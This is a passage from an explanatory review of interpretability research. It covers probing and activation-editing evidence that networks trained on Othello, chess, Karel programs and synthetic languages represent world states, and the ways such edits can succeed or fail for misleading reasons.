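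This correlation is observational, and an unfamiliar game might both blur the attention pattern and cause mistakes. Rohekar and colleagues accept that attention alone captures only associations, and that they need further assumptions to infer causes from it. Their one intervention was to switch off attention heads. Switching off high-scoring heads did more harm than switching off low-scoring ones, so the high-scoring heads matter for legal moves. Unlike Karvonen and the Othello researchers, they did not change a represented disc or piece and calculate which moves should then become legal.

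### Comparing the evidence

The table runs roughly from the strongest causal evidence to the weakest.

| What researchers tested | Kind of edit | What they could predict in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Writing a chosen board | The exact set of legal moves |
| Chess board | Removing one piece | Which moves are legal |
| Maze connections | Switching a connection on or off | A path that fits the new maze |
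| Future chess moves | Swapping and deleting activations | The right move becomes less likely |
| Chess players' skill | Adding or subtracting a direction | More wins or fewer |
| Links between moves | Switching off attention heads | Which heads matter more for legal moves |
| Hidden poker cards | None | Nothing |

This order reflects how specific each prediction was and is a poor guide to how much each network can do. Leela plays far better chess than Karvonen's networks, but the evidence about its look-ahead is less direct because specifying a counterfactual future is much harder than removing a pawn from c2.

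## Programs and other synthetic languages

The rules of chess and Othello are fixed, so researchers experimenting with these games mostly treat the meaning of a move as given. In a synthetic language, they can choose what each word means and later change it, which gives them another way to test whether a fact comes from a network's activations or from the probe.

### Beakers and treasure chests

An early experiment of this kind used BART and T5, two language models pretrained on ordinary text. Each has an encoder, which turns the input into activations, and a decoder, which generates a continuation from them. The encoder processes the whole input at once, so its activations for an early word can reflect information from several sentences later.

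In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) trained both models further to predict how two kinds of text continue. The Alchemy texts list what some beakers contain ("the first beaker has 2 green"), then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. They never state what the beakers contain after an instruction. The TextWorld texts are transcripts of simple adventure games in which the player opens chests and picks up keys.

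A linear probe then predicted the final state. For each beaker, it used only the activations for the words describing that beaker's initial contents. The table gives the percentage of beakers, or of objects and pairs of objects, for which the probe predicted every fact correctly.

| Source of the answer | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of BART | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| Probe of T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
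| Best probe of a network without pretraining on ordinary text | 62.8% | 81.2% |
| Probe of a network with random weights | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 62.7% | 74.1% |

The Alchemy figures are less impressive than they look because most beakers end up unchanged. If the probe of T5 was right about every unchanged beaker, it was right about only a third of the ones that changed. Still, it recovered all the beakers at once in 14.3% of cases, while assuming that nothing changes never gives a completely correct state. The comparison with random weights also suggests that the probe wasn't computing the changes itself.

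Li, Nye and Andreas also swapped activations, using a version of Alchemy with computer-generated text. They used two texts that started with the same beakers, the first ending by draining beaker 1 and the second by draining beaker 2. They then replaced the encoder's activations for the description of beaker 2 in the first text with the corresponding activations from the second. If these activations represent what the beakers contain, the decoder should treat both beakers as empty, although neither text describes that situation.

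| Activations given to the decoder | BART: instructions that fit two empty beakers | T5: the same |
|---|---|---|
| From the first text | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| From the second text | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Mixed | 57.7% | 75.4% |

The swap had a large effect in the predicted direction. However, the drained beaker was always the one in the latest instruction, so the swapped activations might represent "just mentioned" rather than "empty". A text that drained only half of the beaker would help distinguish the two. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested language models on Alchemy using their predictions instead of a probe, and reported results contrary to those of Li, Nye and Andreas. Adding the true state to the training texts significantly improved the models' predictions, which suggests they had not been tracking it well on their own.

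### Learning to program a robot

BART and T5 had been trained on a great deal of English before these experiments, so nobody could say exactly what they had learned from it. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, avoided this problem by training a network with 350 million weights from scratch. They used programs written in a small part of Karel, a teaching language for controlling a robot on a grid. The five commands were move, turnRight, turnLeft, putMarker and pickMarker.

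The training set contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each program followed five pairs of eight-by-eight grids, which showed the world before and after the program ran but not in between. To test the network, Jin and Rinard gave it five new pairs and had it write a program, always choosing the most probable next command. By the end of training, 92.4% of these programs were correct, meaning that they turned all five starting grids into the right final ones.

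The network reached this level in three phases.

| Phase | Part of training | Programs it wrote | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | First half | Highly repetitive | About 10% |
| Syntax acquisition | Next quarter | Increasingly varied | From 10% to 25% |
| Semantics acquisition | Last quarter | About as varied as before | From 25% to over 90% |

At one point in the first phase, the network answered every request with nine pickMarker commands.

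At regular intervals during the network's training, Jin and Rinard trained probes to read three facts about the robot: its direction, its position relative to where it started, and whether it faced an obstacle. They averaged the network's activations over all its layers and scored each probe by the geometric mean of its three accuracies. In these experiments, the "current" state is the state after the command that the network is about to write. At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1%, and one with two hidden layers 82.3%.

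In the second half of training, these scores rose with the share of correct programs, and a linear fit explained 82% to 90% of the variation, depending on the probe. We would expect this if the network needed the robot's state to write correct programs. But the evidence is weaker than it appears, because the percentages come from about ten snapshots of one training run, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will be correlated.

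Memory of the training grids can't explain all of the probes' success. Every training program had at least six commands, so the network had never received a grid showing the state after any of the first five. The probe with one hidden layer still located the robot 92.9% of the time after one command and 74.9% after five. There was also weak evidence that the network represents future states. The probe with two hidden layers scored 77.3% on the state two commands ahead, compared with 75.6% for someone who knew the current state perfectly and assumed it would stay the same.

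### Correct programs and code length

This experiment also bears on the compression argument, because Jin and Rinard tracked the network's perplexity on the programs in the test set. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average code length per token in bits. In the last quarter of training, it kept falling at the same rate as before, while the share of correct programs more than tripled. The code length alone would have given no sign of anything unusual.

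A network might write correct programs even if it can't predict exactly which program appears in the data. If all five commands are equally likely, a program of eight commands takes 8 × log₂ 5, or 18.6, bits to encode without the grids. The grids rule out most programs, but several usually remain because, for example, two left turns have the same effect as two right turns. Suppose that 16 equally likely programs would produce the right final grids. A perfect predictor would still need four bits to encode the one in the data, but the network could write any of the 16 and be correct.

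Jin and Rinard conclude that the network consistently underfitted the program text even as it generated more correct programs. Its perplexity on the original programs stayed above its perplexity on the programs it generated by a constant margin, and the generated programs became shorter on average than those it had trained on. They acknowledge that always choosing the most probable command explains part of both differences, but argue that the rise in correct programs can't be due entirely to a better fit to the surface statistics of the program text.

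This counts against using code length to measure how much a network has learned about the meaning of programs, but not against Sutskever's claim that training on prediction can produce such learning. The network was trained only to predict tokens, and the grids help to predict a program only through what its commands do.

### Changing what the commands mean

As with the first Othello probes, the probe itself might have computed the state from activations that encoded only the starting grids and a list of commands. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. Control tasks with random labels can't test it, because random states would not follow from the commands under any rules.

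Their test goes as follows.

1. Save the network's activations while it writes a program.
2. Give the commands new meanings, run the same program again from the same starting grids, and record the new states.
3. Train a new probe to predict these states from the saved activations.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of the original probe.

If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the original probe learned the real ones. If the activations represent the robot's real state, the new probe has to translate from that state, which should be harder.

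Jin and Rinard tried two sets of new meanings.

| Command | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| move | move | move | turn left |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |

Suppose the robot faces north and the next two commands are turnRight and move. Under the original meaning, the robot turns east and then moves one square east. Under the flipped meaning, it turns west and then moves one square west. Under the adversarial meaning, turnRight moves it one square north, and move then turns it to face west. The activations are the same in all three cases, and only the answers the probe must learn differ.

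The table shows the scores for the current state.

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

For the probe with one hidden layer, accuracy falls by 2.4 points with the flipped meanings and 12.4 with the adversarial ones. The small fall for the flipped meanings makes sense, because without obstacles the robot's new path is a mirror image of the old one, and a probe that could read the real state would only have to reflect it. With two hidden layers, the fall for the adversarial meanings is only 6.2 points, presumably because a more powerful probe can do more of the translation.

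Jin and Rinard take the falls in accuracy as evidence that some of the meaning was already in the activations rather than supplied by the original probe. But they didn't change the network or its activations, so this experiment can't show whether the network uses the robot's state to choose its next command.

### A fairer comparison

In a later paper, Jin and Rinard criticised their own test. Under the original meanings, two of the five commands put down or pick up a marker, which doesn't affect the robot's direction or position, so the probe could ignore them. Under the adversarial meanings, every command turns or moves the robot, so the resulting states might be harder to predict whatever the activations contain.

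The final grids in the network's input were a second problem. They came from running programs under the original meanings, so they contained information about those meanings but not about the new ones. To check this in the first paper, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and supplied the original programs. The score of the probe with one hidden layer fell to 62.3%. The flipped meanings gave almost exactly the same score, while the adversarial ones gave 50.2%. So the small gap for the flipped meanings depended on the final grids, but the larger gap for the adversarial meanings did not.

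Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, set out when such a comparison is fair. Let A(M, N) be the accuracy of a probe for meanings N on a network trained under meanings M. If M is the original set and M′ a new one, we would like to know

A(M, M) − A(M′, M),

which is how much better we can read the original states because the network trained on programs with the original meanings. Measuring this directly would require training a second network under M′. It is much cheaper to keep the first network and train another probe, which gives

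A(M, M) − A(M, M′).

If A(M, M′) is at least as large as A(M′, M), the cheap difference can't be larger than the one we want. So if the cheap difference is positive, training on the original meanings must have helped. (They add the condition that A(M′, M′) is at least A(M, M), so that the same reasoning works with the two sets of meanings exchanged.)

They argue that these conditions hold if the new meanings only rearrange turnRight, turnLeft and move. In their main test, turnRight meant turnLeft, turnLeft meant move, and move meant turnRight. Strictly, symmetry doesn't guarantee the first condition here, because reversing a three-way rotation gives a different rotation. The symmetry argument does hold for a swap of two commands, and swapping move with turnLeft gave nearly identical results.

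This time they used random programs instead of the network's own and replaced the final grids with copies of the starting grids. They also distinguished states after six to ten commands, which had appeared in the network's training data as final grids, from earlier and later states, which had not.

| States | Probe | Accuracy | Advantage over the new meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 commands | One hidden layer | about 48% | about 12 points |
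| After 6–10 commands | Two hidden layers | about 51% | about 15 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 commands | One hidden layer | about 52% | about 4 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 commands | Two hidden layers | about 58% | about 7 points |

The advantage was also positive for linear probes and for probes trained on one group of states and tested on the other. The probes were more accurate on the states that never appeared in training, but less of that accuracy came from the network. States after one or two commands are easy to work out, so the probes may have computed more of the answer themselves in those cases.

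When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the advantage was close to zero. They attribute this to the similarity between a path and its mirror image. A researcher who had tried only that swap might have concluded that the results came entirely from what the probe itself had learned.

### Two kinds of intervention

Jin and Rinard call their method an intervention, but it differs from the edits to Othello-GPT.

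| | Changing the meanings | Editing the activations |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher changes | The correct answers, and the probe trained on them | Activations during a run |
| What stays the same | The network, its activations and its output | The weights and the input |
| What it tests | Whether the probe supplied the meaning | Whether the output depends on the representation |

The imaginary lamp networks show why changing the meanings can't replace editing the activations. Network B stores whether the lamp is on but answers by counting presses. Suppose we change the meanings so that waiting switches the lamp and pressing does nothing. B keeps no record of the waits, so a new probe would do no better than guessing, and we would rightly conclude that B's activations reflect the original meanings. But only editing the stored bit would show that B doesn't use it to answer.

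If a Karel robot has just turned to face east and its target is two squares further east, the network should next write move, move. If we edited the network's activations to represent a robot facing west, it should first write two turns. Jin and Rinard did no experiment of this kind, but Beckmann and colleagues did something similar for the taxi network. They inserted the representation of an intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's representation then grew the most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets.

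In 2026, researchers found a trained network that resembles Network B. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit in position D, counting from zero on the right, is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.94, so the digit is 15. The networks were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of N and B that were not in their training data.

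This formula suggests an algorithm that first computes Bᴰ, then the quotient, and then the remainder. Linear probes seemed to confirm it. At the token for D, they read Bᴰ almost perfectly and the quotient with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.50 for a linear calculation from N, B and D themselves. (Untrained networks did nearly as well in some cases, which was a warning sign.)

Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output tokens read from the D token with what they would have read on a different input. If the output tokens were reading the quotient, a replacement from a run with N = 100, where the quotient is 6.25, should change the answer from 15 to 6. But the answer never changed when the two inputs differed only in N or only in B. When they differed only in D, the answer switched to the other input's digit 99.84% of the time. The output tokens therefore read only D from that location,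 although a probe could decode the quotient there.

Further tests suggested that N, B and D reach the output tokens mostly by separate routes and combine there. Darade and Thorat limit their conclusion to the route they traced, and don't fully explain how the network forms the final answer. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* calls a representation "inert" if a probe can read it but the network doesn't use it for the task at hand.

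### Editing a causal model

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, built a language whose strings describe small systems of causes and effects, and then edited the network's representation of such a system. Each system has four variables, and each variable depends on the earlier ones:

Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + the sum of wᵢⱼVᵢ over all i < j.

Uⱼ is a small random disturbance, and wⱼⱼ is a constant. Each of the ten numbers w can be −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems. Every system has a four-letter name.

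One type of string gives a system's name, fixes at most two variables at chosen values, and lists noisy values for the variables. The other type contains counterfactual questions and their answers. For example, suppose V₂ depends on V₁ with a weight of 1 and no constant term, and we observe V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 1.2. The disturbance is then 0.2, so if V₁ had been −2, V₂ would have been −2 + 0.2 = −1.8.

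The training data included no counterfactual questions about 1,000 of the systems. On such questions, the transformer's average error was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always giving the average answer. It can't have memorised the answers, so it must have learned something about each system from the noisy data and combined this with a general method learned from other systems.

The edit changed the network's representation of one of the system's weights. In the example above, changing the weight from 1 to 0 should change the answer from −1.8 to 1.2, because V₁ would no longer affect it. Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained linear probes to read the weights from the activations at the end of a system's name. They then used gradient descent, as in the first Othello edits, to alter the third layer's activations so that one represented weight changed from 0 to 1. The network's answers changed to match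 the ones they had calculated for the altered system.

This is a specific prediction, and damage to the network would be unlikely to produce the right numbers. But the shorter of the paper's two published versions shows only this one edit and gives no success rate. The choice of layer is also puzzling, because on systems outside its training data, the probe for this weight was right only 40% of the time at the third layer, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing, compared with 76% at the seventh. A search through the activations might have changed the output through information other than what the probe reads.

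Butkus and Kriegeskorte present their results as a response to Judea Pearl's argument that networks trained only to predict can learn only associations. Their training strings describe interventions and include worked counterfactuals, so the network didn't have to discover causes from observation alone. They reply that ordinary text also describes people intervening in the world and reasoning about what would happen.

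A network might still learn causal structure imperfectly. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) shows that transformers trained on next-token prediction don't learn to rely only on the earlier tokens that are causally relevant. In the paper's synthetic setting, this prevents a kind of generalisation to unfamiliar data, regardless of model size or the amount of training data. A modified training method achieves this generalisation.

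### Tracking changes without storing each state

Karel programs run one command at a time, but a network might not follow them that way. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a simpler task, in which a model receives a series of reshuffles of a few objects and must give their final order. They used probes and activation swaps to compare several possible algorithms and found no evidence that the models computed the order after each reshuffle in turn.

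Instead, the models combined neighbouring reshuffles into one, then combined the results, and so on:

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃).

After three layers, the activations at a token can cover the last eight reshuffles. Until they cover every reshuffle so far, they represent the combined effect of a block of reshuffles rather than the current order of the objects. A probe for the current order would fail in those layers even though the network was partway to the right answer, so a failed probe for a state may mean that the network is representing transitions at that point. Some models also used a shortcut, first working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. Chance largely determined which method a model learned, and the method sometimes made a significant difference on long sequences.

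Researchers have begun to look for similar representations in models that write ordinary code. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that linear probes can read four properties of a program from a coding agent's activations while the agent works. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) transplants activations that represent a programming strategy, such as iteration, from one prompt to another. The model then often writes exactly the program it would have written if asked directly to use that strategy. In one case, the transplant produced a Java program in the style of Haskell, because the activations also carried information about the language they came from. These activations represent a plan for a program, whereas Jin and Rinard probed for the state of the world as a program runs.

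## How an edit can succeed or fail for the wrong reason

A successful edit is good evidence that a network uses a representation only if the output was unlikely to change in the same way for another reason. Since 2023, researchers have found several such reasons, and have also found that an edit can fail even when the network uses the representation.

### A swap that works through a dormant path

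In the lamp example, Network B stored whether the lamp was on but answered by counting button presses. Changing the stored bit had no effect, which correctly showed that B didn't use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network in which a slightly different edit gives the opposite result. We can adapt it to the lamp by writing 1 for on and −1 for off. Suppose one layer has three activations.

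- h₁ is the stored bit, which no later step reads.
- h₂ is 0 on every input, but would affect the answer if it were anything else.
- h₃ comes from the count of presses.

The output is 2h₂ + h₃, and the network answers "on" if this is positive.

Researchers often swap activations along one direction only, because a network may spread a fact over many neurons. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the swap is

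h′ = h + (v·h_other − v·h)v,

where h_other comes from the other run. Suppose the lamp is on and we swap in activations from a run in which it is off. For v, we choose the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, which is (0.71, 0.71). The "on" run measures 0.71 along this diagonal and the "off" run −0.71, a difference of −1.41. The swap therefore adds −1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (−1, −1), which moves h₁ and h₂ from (1, 0) to (0, −1).

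| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, no edit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (on) |
| Lamp off, no edit | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (off) |
| Lamp on, swap h₁ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (on) |
| Lamp on, swap h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (on) |
| Lamp on, swap along the diagonal | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 (off) |

Swapping h₁ alone does nothing because no later step reads it, and swapping h₂ alone does nothing because it is the same in both runs. The diagonal swap uses the difference in h₁ to push h₂ away from zero, so the answer changes just as it would if the network used its stored bit. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like h₂ dormant.

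Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave the milk to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found attention heads that carry a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this signal to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swaps change the output as desired. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden activations of that layer's MLP, which processes each token's stream separately and had seemed to contribute little to this task.

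The table shows how much each swap reduced the network's preference for the right name. At 100%, the preference disappears.

| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Most of the MLP swap's effect depended on such changes. In the residual stream, removing the part that the name-copying heads don't read made little difference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual stream carries the signal and that the MLP direction is an illusion. They also found a working direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

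### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output can make a good direction fail. In the toy network, h₃ carries the answer, but the output stays the same if h₂ rises by 1 and h₃ falls by 2, so part of the h₃ direction counts as having no effect. By their calculation, a swap along the rest of the direction produces only a fifth of the full change.

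That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, the swap has its full effect. But the diagonal also passes the test after rescaling, because this tiny network's output depends on only one direction. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in larger networks. Wu and colleagues are still right, more generally, that a network's real representation of a fact will often extend into directions that the next step ignores, so a large ignored part doesn't prove that a direction is spurious.

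They also point out that the MLP swap changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider the MLP's effect large for a single component, since several components usually share a signal. They admit that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but doubt that this is true of every MLP in which such a direction exists.

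Both groups found a direction in the residual stream that works well. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because every update to a token's stream passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the edit. This objection is weaker against the Othello results because the researchers edited the residual stream and took their directions from probes, without fitting them to the network's output.

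### Activations that no input produces

The diagonal swap set h₂ to −1, a value it never has on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that edits often produce such off-distribution activations. Suppose the natural activations for some state fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also examined three common editing methods, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

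The difference can be harmless, such as when later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which it is not harmless. The network takes two kinds of input, A and B, and answers "A" if any of three units is active. The edit adds the average difference between the A and B activations to the activations for B.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
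| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second B input after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The edit changes the answer to "A" for both B inputs. On the first, it does so only by activating unit 3, which is never active on an ordinary input. Someone who recorded only the answers would count this as a success and learn nothing about how the network normally recognises A.

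The same edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate context value normally has to exceed 1 to produce a third answer, "C", but with the edited input it only has to exceed 0.75. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing each edit in several contexts and reporting how far it moves the activations from natural ones.

Researchers have also added a penalty for moving away from the average of natural activations that represent the intended state. In a small synthetic task, this reduced a measure of the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Edits closer to the natural activations also transferred better to classes that weren't used to fit them. However, an edit that stays close can still activate a hidden path, though the risk is lower.

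### Why a gradient edit resembles an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer, such as a photograph of a dog that still looks like a dog to people but is labelled a cat by the classifier. One way to make one is to calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's loss and change all the pixels a little in the direction that favours "cat". The first Othello edits used the same method, with a probe as the classifier and the network's activations as the input.

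These searches succeed easily because many tiny changes add up. Suppose that a linear probe reads 512 activations and that its weights have an average size of 0.5. Changing every activation by 0.01 in the right direction shifts the probe's score by

512 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2.56.

An edit might change the probe's answer from "black" to "white" without affecting the rest of the network much. In Emneby and colleagues' experiment on beliefs, edits based on the most accurate probe failed for a similar reason.

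An edit that changes the probes' output without changing what the network uses is more likely to fail than to succeed for the wrong reason. In the Othello experiment, the gradient came only from the probes, so the search had no information about which moves the network would predict. Changing the probes' output wouldn't by itself produce the right legal moves on one board after another. Distributed alignment search carries more risk of a false success because it trains directly on the network's output and can use any path that gives the desired answer.

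### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Testing whether a network follows an algorithm requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The general definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated this map can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves, under five assumptions, that without such a limit any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network.

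1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

We can think of the map as a giant lookup table. Under the second assumption, the activations identify the input exactly, so the table can label them with whatever values the algorithm's variables would have. When a swap changes these labels, the table can map the new labels to activations that produce the algorithm's new answer, which exist under the third assumption. Every swap then gives the right result, but only because the table already contains the algorithm.

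The same paper's experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. For the task with two names, nonlinear maps reached 100% swap accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's ability to do the task.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on inputs outside the data used to find it. The nonlinear maps did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard, but we still have to decide how complicated a map to allow. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss facts that the network stores nonlinearly, but success means nothing if we allow any map. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg face the same choice when they require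 researchers to fix a class of simple probes in advance.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards: assigning separate parts of the system to each variable, penalising maps that ignore real influences, and changing several variables at once. These make a contrived map harder to construct but don't rule it out.

A successful edit is also weaker evidence when it comes from a flexible search. In the earlier illustration, success raised the chance that the network used the representation from 20% to 90%, because an edit to an unused representation would rarely work. If the search could find a working edit 60% of the time even when the representation was unused, success would raise the chance only to 23%.

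### Linear maps can invent features too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that requiring a linear map isn't enough. If one direction in a network's activations separates inputs by some fact, and an unrelated direction can steer the output, a linear map can connect the two so that swapping the fact appears to control the output. They call this a parasite feature. The network may use the first direction for something else, unlike the ignored direction in the MLP.

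To demonstrate this, they invented an agreement rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("The woman next to the counter are"). There is no reason to expect Pythia-1b, a language model that handles ordinary agreement well, to follow this rule. Yet they found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender made the model favour the verb form the invented rule predicts.

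The same thing happened with a more plausible algorithm, one for addition. Llama 3.1 8B might add 27 and 64 by first working out whether the last digits produce a carry. If so, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations of the activations had failed to reveal such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to find it. Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions the map used. The model's accuracy on ordinary additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on those dimensions, though other parts of the network might have compensated for the deletion.

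They also moved the activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded the output at each. For real subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and the activations for plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the parasite features, both groups started in a region where the edit changed nothing, and the direction that separated the groups was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. This test could reveal a parasite feature that a check for off-distribution activations would miss, because other inputs may naturally activate the steering direction.

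### Edits that fail although the network uses the state

Suppose a network stores two copies of the lamp's state and answers "on" if either copy is 1. When the lamp is on, changing one copy to 0 has no effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that copy. When the lamp is off, changing one copy to 1 changes the answer. Redundancy can therefore make an edit work in one direction and fail in the other.

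Later parts of a network may also make up for what an edit removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was removed from a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and might be expected to encourage backups.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair after a deletion is just a later component no longer counteracting the deleted one. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score of the right name, and a later component always subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 2. If we delete the first component, the score falls by 2 instead of 3 because the later component no longer subtracts 1. In the task with two names, all seven attention heads that fit the paper's rule counteracted earlier components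 in this way.

Both explanations imply that a weak effect from editing one place may understate what that place does. Researchers can edit every copy together, or repeat the edit at later layers, as they did when Othello-GPT restored the real board. They can also look for backups by removing the main components and then checking which other removals do more damage than before. But repeating an edit closer to the output makes the edit more likely to supply the answer itself.

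### Writing the answer instead of the state

In the Othello example, changing C4 from black to white should make F4 legal and B3 and B5 illegal. An edit could just raise the probability of F4, without changing the network's representation of the board, and still pass a test of F4 alone.

Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that would make GPT2-XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", fitting each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply carry over the answer from the run on the other fact. That could be done in any model that gives answers, so finding the direction explains nothing about how this one works. A direction fitted to one pair would also probably not work for other facts.

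Makelov and colleagues reached a related conclusion about ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one layer's weights. Earlier researchers had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, across layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, ROME's changes closely match an edit along one direction. The edit stopped working when they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the next step. A successful edit can therefore write a new fact into a layer that never stored the old one. Makelov and colleagues also cite studies in which changing one fact often failed to change others that should follow from it. If an edit really changed where a model represents the Eiffel Tower as being, the model's answer about which country the tower is in should change too.

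### Controls, and what each can miss

The table sets out controls for these problems. Most experiments use only some of them.

| Control | Explanation it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edit random directions by the same amount | Any disturbance of that size would change the output | A spurious direction that a search chose because it works |
| Fit an edit to a false rule or an untrained network | The search can produce the effect almost anywhere | A coincidence that is specific to the real test |
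| Check facts that should not change | The edit alters many things at once | Facts that nobody checked |
| Check several consequences of one edit | The edit writes one answer directly | Separate heuristics that cover every consequence tested |
| Swap in activations from a real input | Unnatural activations cause the effect | An answer copied along with the state |
| Write a state that no input could produce | The edit recreates a familiar case | Effects of unnatural activations |

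Random directions are a weaker control than they seem. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.04 to any given direction, where 1 means identical. A random edit therefore barely changes any one feature that the network uses, and a direction found by search can easily do better. An edit fitted to a false rule is a fairer control because its search has the same freedom.

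*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures the reliability of probe-based edits by their completeness (how fully they change the chosen property) and selectivity (how little they change others). Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently, to describe probes. Every method tested had a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity. Edits that wrote a different value were more complete and more reliable than edits that removed the property, even when the two methods were otherwise almost identical. Nonlinear edits were more reliable than linear ones in early and middle layers, but not in later layers. The most reliable edits also had the most consistent effects on the model's behaviour.

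*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that a more powerful edit may change the target more completely but also do more collateral damage. This trade-off makes a strong effect on the output harder to interpret, because the damage might have caused it.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, compared ten methods that learn how to edit with swapping in activations computed from the real image at that moment. They used three visual simulators, which are "world models" in the reinforcement learning sense, and three games or control tasks. Each simulator's predictions become the input for its later ones, so the researchers could make one edit and see whether its effect lasted. The swaps improved the next eight predictions in all nine combinations of simulator and task, and did better than the best learned edit in eight of them.

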